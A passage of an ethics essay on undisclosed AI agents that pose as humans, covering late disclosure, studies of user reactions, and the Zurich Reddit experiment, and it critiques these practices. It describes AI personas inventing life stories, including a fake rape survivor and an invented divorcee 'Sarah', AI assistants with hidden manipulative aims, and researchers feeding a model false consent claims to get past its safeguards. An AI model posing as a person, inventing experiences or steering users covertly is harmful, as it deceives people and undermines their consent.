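The argument about apologies seems too strong when there was a good reason for the deception. Someone who breaks a promise to take a neighbour to hospital can know beforehand that she will apologise and still mean the apology. But the argument applies well to an operator who apologises to past customers while continuing to deceive new ones. An operator who left out the notice by mistake, and has since added it, is in a much better position to apologise.

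The main reply to the irreversibility argument is that people can withdraw their data. This seems to give back some control, because a subject has an interest in what others do with her results as well as in whether she takes part, and she can still decide about the results after the debriefing. A few people do withdraw. Greenspan and Loftus removed nine participants from their first experiment and five from their second because those participants withdrew their consent after learning the truth.

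Withdrawal is only a partial remedy. Um is right that it doesn't restore the chance to refuse at the start, and it also depends on people hearing about it. Researchers did not ensure in any of the 42 online studies that participants could withdraw their data after learning of the deception.

Unlike most experiments, a conversation with an undisclosed agent may still be going on when the person is told. Someone who has exchanged 20 messages with Agent D can't consent to those 20, but she can still decide whether to write the next one. The longer disclosure is delayed, the more messages she will have exchanged before she can make that choice.

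### Telling a user late that the agent was artificial

An operator that tells users the truth afterwards can completely reverse some of the consequences. It can refund a purchase that a customer made because she thought an employee had recommended it. It can also delete stored messages, and should include any copies set aside for training other systems. But it can't make an employee forget messages he has already read.

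If an undisclosed agent has changed someone's opinion, the operator can only partly correct the effect, and first has to work out what needs correcting. Experimenters retract false information when they debrief participants, but an undisclosed agent may have said nothing false except about itself. If it gave a customer sound arguments, learning that they came from software gives her no reason to change her mind.

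But suppose that Agent D, calling itself Sarah, helped persuade a user to leave her husband by saying that leaving its own was the best decision it ever made. The story was invented, so it was worthless as evidence. By the time the user finds out, she may, like Anderson's subjects, have thought of many reasons of her own, and some may be good. The operator can help her reconsider by telling her that this particular story was invented. Telling her only that Sarah was an AI might do as little to counter the story's influence as the typical debriefing did to counter the red jacket's.

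Telling a user the truth afterwards cannot take back a confidence she has shared. If she told Agent D about an affair, deleting the messages will stop others from reading them, but she has still told a company something she meant for one sympathetic person. She may also accept that Sarah never existed and still miss her. Greenspan and Loftus quote a participant from an earlier study of false memories who similarly accepted that a childhood balloon ride had never happened, but added, "I really still have images of the balloon."

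An adequate late disclosure should therefore correct each false belief that the operator encouraged, offer to reverse what is still reversible, and be honest about the rest. For Agent D, it might read like this:

> An AI system wrote the replies you received from "Sarah" between 3 and 20 March, and no one on our staff has read your messages. We made up Sarah's name, her photograph and the story of her divorce that she told you on 9 March. We presented the system as a person because we thought you would write more openly, and we should have told you the truth at the start. We have stopped doing this. People often keep an impression after learning that it had no basis. You may still think of Sarah as someone who has been through a divorce, so it may help to look again at anything you decided because of her story. We can delete your messages, but we can't give you back the choice of whether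 to send them. You can keep using the service or leave. If you would like to talk to a person about this, you can call our counsellor today.

Every sentence in the notice would have to be true, including the one about who has read the messages. The operator should send it to everyone affected as soon as it can, without waiting for them to reopen the chat window. It should also check that people have understood, preferably by asking which parts of Sarah's story were real rather than having them tick a box.

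Even a good notice may not convince everyone. Greene and colleagues warn that a correction works less well when people distrust its source, and Sarah's correspondents have good reason to distrust the operator who invented her. They might be more likely to believe an independent counsellor or a regulator.

Agent A's customers need much less. One sentence saying that an AI system answered their question, with a link for deleting the chat, would correct the only false belief they are likely to have. The sentence is so short that the operator could just as easily put it at the top of the chat window before the customer types anything.

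## What people do when they learn their partner was an AI

Most participants in the debriefing studies had been wrong about a test score, a shock machine or the purpose of an experiment. The Berkeley players who learned that their partner was a computer are closer to the case of an undisclosed agent, but they had exchanged only money with it. In a few newer studies, people talked to an AI, or dealt with a company that used one, before learning something that had been hidden from them. Some of these studies are small, and in several the hidden fact was a motive rather than that the agent was artificial.

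### Seven days of messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is about scammers who befriend people online before asking them for money. The researchers recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was an AI. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 10 dropped out for lack of time or interest, leaving 22.

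By the end of the week, these 22 participants trusted the AI more than the human partner and were sending it most of their messages. Some had wondered whether it was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One participant had asked the partner about using AI and believed the answer. After the reveal, this participant wrote that they had really enjoyed the conversations and added, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

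When the researchers told participants that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias. That bias may explain why odd moments later looked like obvious signs, but it doesn't fully explain why people chose correctly. If all 22 had been guessing, about 11 would have been right, and the chance of 20 or more being right would have been less than 1 in 10,000. So the messages must have contained real clues that participants had noticed and explained away, or hadn't thought to look for. Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about people who read AI-written answers and overlooked the evidence in them.

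The reveal also made the task much easier, because it told participants that exactly one of their two partners was an AI, and they could compare them. The people who gave the 20 correct answers had failed to work this out for a week, when knowing would have been useful to them. Their answers are therefore weak support for an operator's claim that people could have worked it out for themselves.

We know much less about how participants felt. Their trust scores describe how they saw their partners during the week, not how much trust remained after the reveal. The researchers recorded no adverse events, but they were monitoring messages for distress, and a person can be quite sad about losing a friend without being flagged. Only one participant is reported as being unable to believe it, but the remark fits what we would expect from users of Agent D.

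### What a lie adds to a bad result

In Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's *AI-washing* (2025), 401 Americans imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. In the scenario, they fell ill some months later, the policy paid less than they had expected, and they learned whether AI had calculated their cover. They then rated their feelings on seven-point scales. Higher scores are worse for the company in the betrayal column and better for it in the other two.

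| What the company said | What it did | Betrayal | Attitude to company | Intention to renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We don't use AI" | Used AI | 5.51 | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| "We use AI" | Used AI | 5.06 | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| "We use AI" | Didn't use AI | 5.20 | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| "We don't use AI" | Didn't use AI | 4.37 | 3.39 | 3.06 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare a company that falsely denied using AI (first row) with one that denied it honestly (last row), and find a large difference in betrayal, 5.51 against 4.37. Only part of this 1.14-point difference is associated with the lie, because the first company also used AI and the last did not. A company that openly used AI (second row) scored 5.06, so 0.69 points appear without any lie, and the remaining 0.45 are associated with the lie.

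The 0.45 difference is probably real, since it is about two and a half times its standard error, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. People were about as unwilling to renew with an insurer that had been open about its AI (2.04) as with one that had lied (1.95). Even the honest insurer that used no AI scored above the midpoint for betrayal, presumably because it hadn't paid what people expected.

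So the study supports only the claim that, when a case has already gone badly, people feel somewhat more betrayed if the company also denied using AI. This is more modest than its headline comparison suggests. The AI calculated a sum and never spoke to anybody, and no version of the company stayed silent about using AI, so the result bears on Agent C, which lies when asked, but is little evidence about Agent A. It would be useful to know how people would rate an insurer that paid in full but had lied about its AI. The pain patients' ratings suggest that people would mind the lie less, but would still mind it.

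### Learning about a hidden motive

People can know that they are talking to an AI and still be wrong about its purpose. In Smith, Eslami and colleagues' *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic such as managing money. They knew it was an AI, but not that it had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful choice. Half saw no warnings. After the third reply, the others began to see warnings that named the AI's tactics and the aims behind them. Afterwards the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim.

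Participants also rated AI assistants in general, once before the conversation and once after this debriefing, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Belief about AI assistants in general | No warning: before → after | Warned during the chat: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 (could be chance) | 4.61 → 4.18 |
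| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Trust fell on nearly every measure, and by about half a point for honesty. This is spillover, since participants had met one manipulative assistant and then rated the others lower. The size of the spillover is uncertain because every participant met that assistant and was debriefed. Without a comparison group that talked to an honest assistant, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the manipulation, the reveal, or answering the same questions twice. Participants also gave their second answers only minutes after the reveal, and Epley and Huff's three-month follow-up shows why it would be useful to ask again later.

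The study concealed a motive, so it doesn't show whether people who discover an undisclosed agent come to distrust AI in this way. I suspect some do, but the more worrying effect would be distrust of other people, which Smith and colleagues had no reason to ask about.

In the study, late disclosure lowered people's opinion of the AI's advice, by about a point for accuracy, but they still thought better of it than people who had been warned in time. On a 100-point scale, people without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, and those with warnings moved 3.3. After the debriefing, both groups knew what the AI had been doing, but those who had learned it late still rated its advice as more accurate (3.93 against 3.15 out of 7) and were more inclined to follow it (3.63 against 2.81).

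This fits the experiments on beliefs that persist after their evidence is discredited, in which people kept the reasons they had collected before the correction. However, the warned group also got an explanation with each reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. That group might have done less well with only a single sentence at the start.

Shoppers seem to react similarly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people, in which an AI steered customers towards sponsored books. After the researchers revealed that the AI had been trying to persuade them, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Most people may have liked the book, or found reasons to like it after choosing it. Few minded enough to give their book back, but an operator would be wrong to treat that as consent to being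 steered.

### The Koko episode

For a while, the most widely quoted evidence about real users came from Koko, an online mental health service whose users support one another. On 6 January 2023, its co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to provide support to about 4,000 people. According to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris said that people had rated the AI-composed messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times had halved. But he wrote that the approach stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write the messages, and he described simulated empathy as weird and empty.

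This reads like a field experiment on Agent D. People in distress liked the kind messages they received, but stopped liking them when they learned that the messages came from an AI. Critics also saw it as an experiment and asked why nobody had obtained the users' consent.

Morris then corrected nearly all of that reading in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, saying that the "people" who learned about the machine were Morris and the Koko team, not unwitting users. No user had chatted directly with GPT-3. People who wanted to help could ask "Koko Bot" for a draft, then edit, send or reject it. Morris said Koko had explained this when users signed up, and that each message written this way carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports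 that Morris also said the feature was opt-in and the first tweet could have been better worded.

Popular Science, citing New Scientist, reported that Koko's users did not appear to have received any up-front alert. The New Scientist report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, said there had initially seemed to be a period when recipients were completely unaware, and then gave Morris's denial. Gizmodo also questioned how well Koko had informed its users, and noted that no ethics board had reviewed the test. In its own statement, *Can harnessing AI help improve well being*, Koko said its clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for future work, including ethics board approval.

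Whichever account is right, the episode doesn't show how users react to learning the truth. If every message carried the note, users could see that a bot had helped and still rated the messages highly. If some users didn't get the note, they liked messages they took to be wholly human, and nobody recorded what they thought later. The sense that simulated empathy is empty came from the team that had built the feature and knew about it all along. The anger, as Gizmodo points out, came from Twitter users, not Koko users.

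According to New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, Koko's users had been angry about an earlier bot, which Koko released without notice and which analysed what they wrote without letting them opt in. They objected to being analysed without their consent, rather than to mistaking a bot for a person.

There is better evidence for what Morris seems to have felt. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) cites an experiment in which Yin, Jia and Wakslak told people that a response came from a human or from an AI, whatever its real source. AI responses could help people feel heard, but an AI label weakened the effect. If that holds outside the laboratory, Agent D's operator is right that honesty would make the service less comforting, and part of the comfort depends on a false belief.

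### What disclosure costs the operator

An operator who discloses at the start avoids these reactions but may lose business. Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020) describes the 2019 study with the largest reported loss. In that study, undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a machine, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were also ruder.

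A later field experiment found a much smaller effect of disclosure. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, worked with a Chinese freight platform whose voice chatbot calls truck drivers to offer them loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. Drivers were around 11% less likely to respond if the chatbot said at the start that it was a bot. The two studies measured different things, and a driver who wants work has more reason to stay on the line than someone who answers a sales call.

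Xu and colleagues also gave some versions of the bot interjections and filler words, such as "um". These raised the response rate by more than 5.6% and drivers' intention to accept an order by more than 10.1%. The fillers helped about as much when the bot had disclosed what it was, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*. This is awkward for Agent B's operator. The human touches that mislead customers when nobody mentions AI seem to work nearly as well on customers who know, so the operator could keep some of them, add one honest sentence, and lose little. (Drivers also told the more human-sounding bot more about themselves, which might worry us for other reasons, but not because they took it for a person.)

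In a third experiment, labelling a chatbot's content as AI-generated did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included its persuasive aim and an order to conceal that aim. That group moved by only 6.3 points, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

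At least 98% of the group without a label already knew that they were talking to an AI, so there was almost no mistake for a label to correct. Nearly 30% of that group also wrongly remembered having seen one. The result therefore doesn't show that people don't care whether they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a finding that is more relevant to undisclosed agents. In Boissin and colleagues (2025), a conversation persuaded people about equally well whether they believed that they were talking to an AI or to a human. The quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, at least if it doesn't rest on the speaker's own experience, and people seem to treat arguments roughly that way, but not sales calls or sympathy.

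Debriefed subjects can only guess whether they would have acted differently if they had known their partner was an AI. In these experiments, the researchers tested this by telling some people and not others, at random, and comparing what they did. If the 11% is a relative drop, then of every 100 drivers who responded to the undisclosed bot, at least 11 would not have responded if it had identified itself as a bot. By the same reasoning, about 80 of every 100 purchases in the 2019 study would not have happened if the customer had been told.

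The amount of business an operator loses by disclosing that its agent is an AI is therefore also a rough measure of how much concealment changes people's choices. An operator who objects that disclosure would ruin the business has more or less conceded that most customers buy because they haven't been told. If disclosure wouldn't reduce sales, it is hard to see why the operator should refuse it.

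The measure is rough because an announcement at the start of a call also gives a busy person a convenient moment to hang up, and a human caller who opened with some other formal statement might lose a few people too. Operators can also reply that customers are prejudiced. If the undisclosed bot was as good as a proficient worker, some of the people who hung up missed something they would have been glad to have. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to tell people how well the bot performs, but it is a weak reason to disregard their preference for a person.

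Not telling people whether they are dealing with an AI can also hurt the operator. In the two laboratory experiments in *Chatbots in Disguise*, people complained to a food delivery service. Some knew they were dealing with a chatbot, some with an agent based on ChatGPT and some with a human, while a fourth group was told nothing about who or what was answering. Only the fourth group behaved strategically to a significant degree and became less satisfied, and it gave the lowest satisfaction ratings of all. Its members reported fewer negative emotions than the others but wrote more negative messages, which suggests that some were exaggerating their annoyance, perhaps to get a better settlement.

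So people who aren't told whether they are talking to a person or an AI don't all assume it's a person. Some may be unsure, and may feel freer to bluff when they don't sense a particular person on the other end. They would presumably bluff just as freely with a human employee who answered in the same unlabeled chat window.

### From subjects to users

The people in most of these experiments had agreed to be studied. Gressel and colleagues' volunteers had even consented knowing that the researchers could not tell them everything beforehand. Users outside a study, such as a shop's customers, have not agreed to any of this, so they will probably resent learning that their partner was an AI more than subjects do.

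Subjects are also more likely to expect a trick. Collins points out that experiments on people and AI often use tricks, and that many do the reverse of concealing an AI, by passing off hand-written answers as an AI's or having human workers pose as chatbots. People who take part in such studies for a living read many debriefings, so the next reveal will surprise them less than it would surprise ordinary users, and laboratory studies should again understate the hurt. Belief may also be hard to measure, because an experienced subject who reads that her partner was an AI may wonder whether the debriefing is false too.

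Expectations could make study subjects either harder or easier to fool than users. Wary subjects should be harder to fool, but Gressel and colleagues had assured theirs that both partners were people, and most of us would believe a university that told us so. Agent A's customer only assumes by default that she is talking to a person, and if she has used a few shop chat windows lately, she may half expect software. A study that begins with such an assurance therefore probably overstates how many of Agent A's customers are mistaken. It better matches the situation of Agent D, whose operator gives the same assurance.

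How people find out probably affects how they react. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants took security advice from two chatbots, one of which the researchers had trained to give wrong answers. At the end, the researchers explained this, taught participants the correct advice, and only then asked them to sign the real consent form. Anyone who declined could have their data deleted and still receive full payment. A user who learns about an undisclosed agent from a news story, or from a mistake no human would make, gets no explanation, no offer to delete data and nobody to ask, so she is likely to react worse than a study participant.

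Many users, however, will never find out that their partner was an AI. They are still deceived, but only people who learn the truth can be upset by it, so an operator who multiplied a laboratory rate of distress by the number of customers would predict far too many upset customers.

Researchers also choose their participants. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress before the week began, read the messages twice a day, and arranged counselling in case something went wrong. Their results describe fairly robust people under supervision. Agent D attracts the people such screening is meant to exclude, and there may be nobody monitoring their messages. This is probably the largest difference between the laboratory and a support service, and it makes the risk look smaller than it would be in a support service.

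Other features of research exaggerate reactions. Experimenters make sure that subjects take in the reveal and then ask how they feel about it, which encourages a reaction. Outside a study, a customer who sees "an AI system answered your question" below a refund confirmation may not read the whole sentence. People who only imagine a situation, like the respondents in the insurance study, may also predict more indignation than they would feel. Findings about reactions to AI also go out of date quickly. The customers who gave up on a disclosed sales bot in 2019 had much less experience of talking to machines than people have now, so the 79.7% figure is likely to be too high for a similar call today.

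These differences apply to different agents, so they don't cancel out. Low stakes, brief attention and growing familiarity all apply to Agent A, so its customers would probably react less strongly than the average laboratory participant. The lack of consent, proper debriefing and screening matters most for Agent D, where people would probably react more strongly than the laboratory average. Better evidence would have to come from people who never agreed to be studied and were later told that they had been dealing with an AI, as happened to users of one Reddit forum in 2025.

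## The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a forum on Reddit, post an opinion, invite strangers to argue them out of it, and award a point called a delta to anyone who does. From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments in these discussions and told the forum's moderators only afterwards. The people who received the comments had never agreed to be studied. The experiment seems to be the best-documented case of operators revealing their own undisclosed agents.

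### What the accounts posted

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe the procedure in *How Far Did They Go?* For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model ranked them, and the top-ranked reply was posted after a random delay. For some replies, the researchers first had a model guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Other replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

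The prompt told the models not to lie about facts or real events, but allowed them to make up a persona with past experiences. Trott points out in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that these instructions contradict each other. One account wrote as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A third, replying to a post about sexual violence against men, claimed to have been a victim of statutory rape at 15; 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints the reply. NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage* reports that a fourth posed as a human while arguing against the view that AI should never interact with humans on social media.

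The accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of 8%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives success rates of 18% for personalised comments and 17% for generic ones, against about 3% for human commenters. The 18% and 17% figures presumably leave out many of the accounts' comments, since both are well above 8%. Using guesses about posters' personal details seems to have added very little.

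Some comments did not include a false biography. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments in an archive that the moderators later released, and found that 42.9% made a first-person claim to some identity. One comment that claimed no identity defended the seasoning of Costco's chicken. But 64.7% of the comments appealed to first-hand experience, which an AI system could not have had, so at most about 35% did neither. These figures are approximate because a language model coded the comments.

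### The forum's rules and the ethics committee's advice

The comment about the chicken looks like mere silence, as with Agent A. However, r/changemyview bans bots and undisclosed AI content, so its members have better reason than Agent A's customers to assume that a commenter who doesn't disclose being an AI is a person. Rule 3 of the forum also made the truth harder to find. In *META*, CMV Mod Team (2025) had to explain that this rule did not stop members from discussing these fake accounts, so it apparently discourages such accusations elsewhere on the forum.

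The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow the part about the rules.

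The moderators add that the committee had considered arguments based on values, but that the researchers later switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. If so, the committee's approval covered less than the researchers suggested when they cited it.

The researchers also gave one of their own models false information about the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt they used to have the model guess users' personal details. The prompt said that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. Trott thinks they did this to get around the model's safeguards.

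### Who told the users

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they finished collecting data. They sent a draft of their results and asked to "debrief" the forum, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The moderators instead complained to the university and waited for its reply. They told the forum themselves on 26 April, in a post that described some of the false identities and listed the 13 accounts still active. They left the accounts' comments up so members could read them in context.

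Neither that post nor the press coverage mentions a message from the researchers to any individual user. A member who replied to one of the accounts and missed both the post and the news may still think she was talking to a person. The researchers could easily have written to her, because they knew which posts they had answered and had searched some of the posters' histories. The archived comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so they had at most about that many original posters to contact.

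People who had awarded deltas needed a message most. Someone who changed her mind partly because of the survivor's story would need to know that this particular story was invented. In Greenspan and Loftus's experiment, a debriefing that didn't name a false detail did little to correct it. The moderators' list would have helped if she remembered which account had answered her, but it omitted the accounts that Reddit had already removed.

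### The complaint and what followed

The moderators asked the university to advise against publication, apologise publicly, review how the study had been approved, and require researchers to obtain moderators' permission in future. The ethics committee replied that it could not forbid publication and did not think the results should be suppressed, since they were important and the risks "minimal". But it had investigated the study, and the principal investigator had received a formal warning.

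Members who commented on the announcement called the experiment "violating", "shameful" and "infuriating". One moderator, Logan MacGregor, also said he felt violated, but thought the researchers were well-meaning (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). One of the researchers told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He banned the accounts and said Reddit was preparing formal legal demands. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). This fits the researchers' figures, since they started with 34 accounts and Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks, while the other 13 stayed in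 use.

The researchers at first refused the moderators' requests. By the end of April they had decided not to publish, and in early May they offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They regretted "the discomfort that the study may have caused", which is not quite the same as regretting the deception. Um's complaint about insincere apologies applies well to their earlier message in March, the first they sent, which apologized for breaking the forum's rules but claimed that doing so had been crucial.

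The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. It also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). This account is hard to reconcile with a formal warning and with the committee's earlier defence of the results. The researchers told the moderators who they were, but the moderators kept the names from the forum at the researchers' request. The threats that followed make this understandable, but users had no identifiable person to hold to account.

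When Swissinfo reported on the experiment, the university was still investigating, Reddit's demands were unresolved, and Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal inquiry. None of these seems to have led to a public result. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) mention the formal warning but no later penalty or lawsuit.

### The case for the experiment

The researchers argued that anyone who wants to sway an election or spread a lie can use the same models, and won't ask for consent first. Earlier experiments had often paid people to take part in artificial conversations. The researchers argued that people who agree to a study can't show how they would behave when they don't suspect manipulation. This is much like Milgram's reason for staging his experiment, and it is at least partly right.

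The researchers had also picked a fairly gentle setting. Members of r/changemyview ask for arguments against their own views, so the accounts supplied something people had requested. The accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that gets about 7,000, or roughly 0.2%. The researchers said a team member had reviewed every comment. They also disclosed the experiment themselves, which an operator with worse motives would not have done. Tom Bartlett, who covered the story for The Atlantic, says in NHPR's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) that he doubts anyone would otherwise have known.

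### The case against it

Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with consent. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people agreed to take part and then talked to a persuader without knowing whether it was a human or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar study in which participants learned at the end which they had talked to. So researchers can get consent without revealing whether the persuader is human, though the Zurich team was right that participants would still know they were in a study. Trott grants that a realistic version would be very hard to run with consent, but says this doesn't make it worth running.

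The value of the added realism is debatable. The researcher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that the general finding agreed with laboratory experiments. That makes it less valuable in hindsight, though nobody could be sure of the agreement beforehand. The design also had problems, including the possibility that some of the supposedly human commenters in the comparison used AI too.

The need for unsuspecting users also doesn't explain why the researchers didn't ask the moderators, since they could have done so privately without alerting any members. The moderators say they would have refused, and the researchers could probably have guessed that. But a refusal would have stopped the experiment, whereas alerting users would have spoiled its results. The moderators weren't hostile to research either. One of them told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached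 them first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

The human review offered limited protection. The researchers' published plan promised to check each comment "before or shortly after" it appeared, so people could have read some comments before anyone had checked them. The reviewers also approved the comment from the rape survivor persona, and Munger wonders in *do not worry about ethical implications* what they could have rejected. According to The Decoder, another account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. They re-examined the comments the moderators had complained about and found no problem "other than the potential ethical issue of impersonation itself". Impersonation was a large exception, and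 the reviewers were unlikely to catch it because the prompt allowed the models to invent personas.

The two sides also disagreed about harm. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities, said the members' distress showed that the study had not been low-risk. That distress counts as harm from the study even if it came from the disclosure and the comments themselves had upset few people. Otherwise, the researchers would have done less harm by never telling anyone, which can't be the right lesson. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University raised the study's wider effects, asking whether members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. Nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

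### What people were angry about

The commenters were artificial, many had false biographies, and the researchers were studying people who had not consented. Any of these facts could make someone angry. Members learned about all of them in the same post, along with the profiling and the broken rules, so their reactions can't show how much each one contributed, though two other cases help a little.

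| Case | Hidden AI commenters | False biographies | Research without consent | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, 2024–25 | Yes | Often | Yes | Intense anger |
| Facebook altering users' news feeds, 2012 | No | No | Yes | Anger, but less personal |
| OpenAI testing its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview | No | No | Used existing posts only | The moderators called it more ethical |

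The Facebook case suggests that a lack of consent is enough to anger many people. Fiesler thought the reaction on Reddit was stronger, and the AI or the biographies may explain why. The setting may also have contributed, since r/changemyview is a smaller community whose members talk directly to one another. The OpenAI case suggests that the moderators did not object to research on AI persuasion as such.

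Some members would probably have minded the AI even without a study. The moderators described the forum as a "decidedly human space", and MacGregor had joined it after leaving most other social media. But both were defending a place with a rule against bots, so their anger is weak evidence of how a shop's customers would feel.

Bartlett thought the impersonation had "really added to the sense of upset", and most of the examples moderators and reporters chose involved it. But a person who invented a rape to win an argument would also make people furious, so part of this anger may have little to do with AI. We also can't tell from these examples how the person who got the reply about Costco's chicken felt.

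The people who spoke up were also a poor sample of the forum's members. The announcement drew about 1,500 comments on a forum of 3.8 million members, so at most about 0.04% of them commented. Those who didn't care had little reason to write, and many who did write had probably never received one of the AI comments. The moderators spoke for the community, but their rule and strong statement don't show how most members felt.

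Members also learned about the experiment from people who had already condemned it. This would have made it awkward to say "I don't mind" in the thread, whereas debriefed subjects may find it awkward to complain. But some of the members who reacted worst may also have stayed silent. Someone who had written about her own abuse and received a reply from an invented survivor might not want to discuss it in public.

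The researchers could fairly easily have gathered better evidence by writing privately to everyone whose post they had replied to, telling them exactly what was false, and asking how they felt about it. Some of these people had received a false life story and others only an argument, so comparing their responses would have given at least a rough idea of how much the biographies mattered.

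## Testing an undisclosed agent against the criteria for waiving consent

The Zurich researchers argued that asking for consent would have spoiled their results. Other researchers have the same problem, and in the United States an ethics board (an institutional review board) may waive consent if their study meets five criteria. A shop doesn't need a board's permission to put an AI in its chat window, but the criteria address much the same question an undisclosed agent raises, which is when someone may involve people in something without telling them what it is.

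### The five criteria

The criteria are in a federal regulation, 45 CFR 46.116(f)(3), which belongs to a set of research rules known as the Common Rule. eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text. Before it waives consent, a board must find and document that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
2. researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
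3. if it uses identifiable private information or biological samples, researchers could not practicably carry it out without using them in identifiable form;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare; and
5. whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

A study has to meet all five criteria. The board can then waive consent, or alter it by letting researchers leave out some of the usual information, such as the study's purpose. Deception studies usually need an alteration, because their subjects agree to take part in something. With an alteration, researchers must still give people "the information that a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part. A full waiver removes this requirement, so people who are told nothing can have less protection under the rule than people who are told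 only part of the truth.

Four of the criteria date from 1991, and a 2017 revision added the fifth, about identifiable data. The FDA, the US drug regulator, adopted all five for low-risk clinical studies in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023).

### The would-have-refused test

Psychologists must also follow the American Psychological Association's Standard 8.07 on deception, which Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* quotes. The standard's largest addition is that the study's value must justify the deception, since none of the five waiver criteria covers whether a study is worth doing.

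Universities often add their own test. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* generally does not allow deception if a fully informed subject would have refused to take part. Oregon State and University of Nevada, Reno's *Informed Consent and Incomplete Disclosure or Deception* (2024) are stricter and generally rule out deception if the participant *may* have declined.

The difference between "would" and "may" matters for the Chinese freight drivers, at least 11% of whom responded to a voice chatbot only because it hadn't said it was a bot. Any one driver would probably have responded anyway, so the bot might pass Brandeis's version of the test. But it fails Oregon State's, because any of them may have declined if told. The operator can't find out which drivers would have declined without telling all of them that it's a bot.

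An Australian guideline has a version of the test that is easier to use with groups. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 13 other guidelines from around the world. The Australian guideline allows a waiver only if there is "no known or likely reason for thinking that participants would not have consented". An experiment in which 11% of people dropped out after learning the truth would surely provide such a reason.

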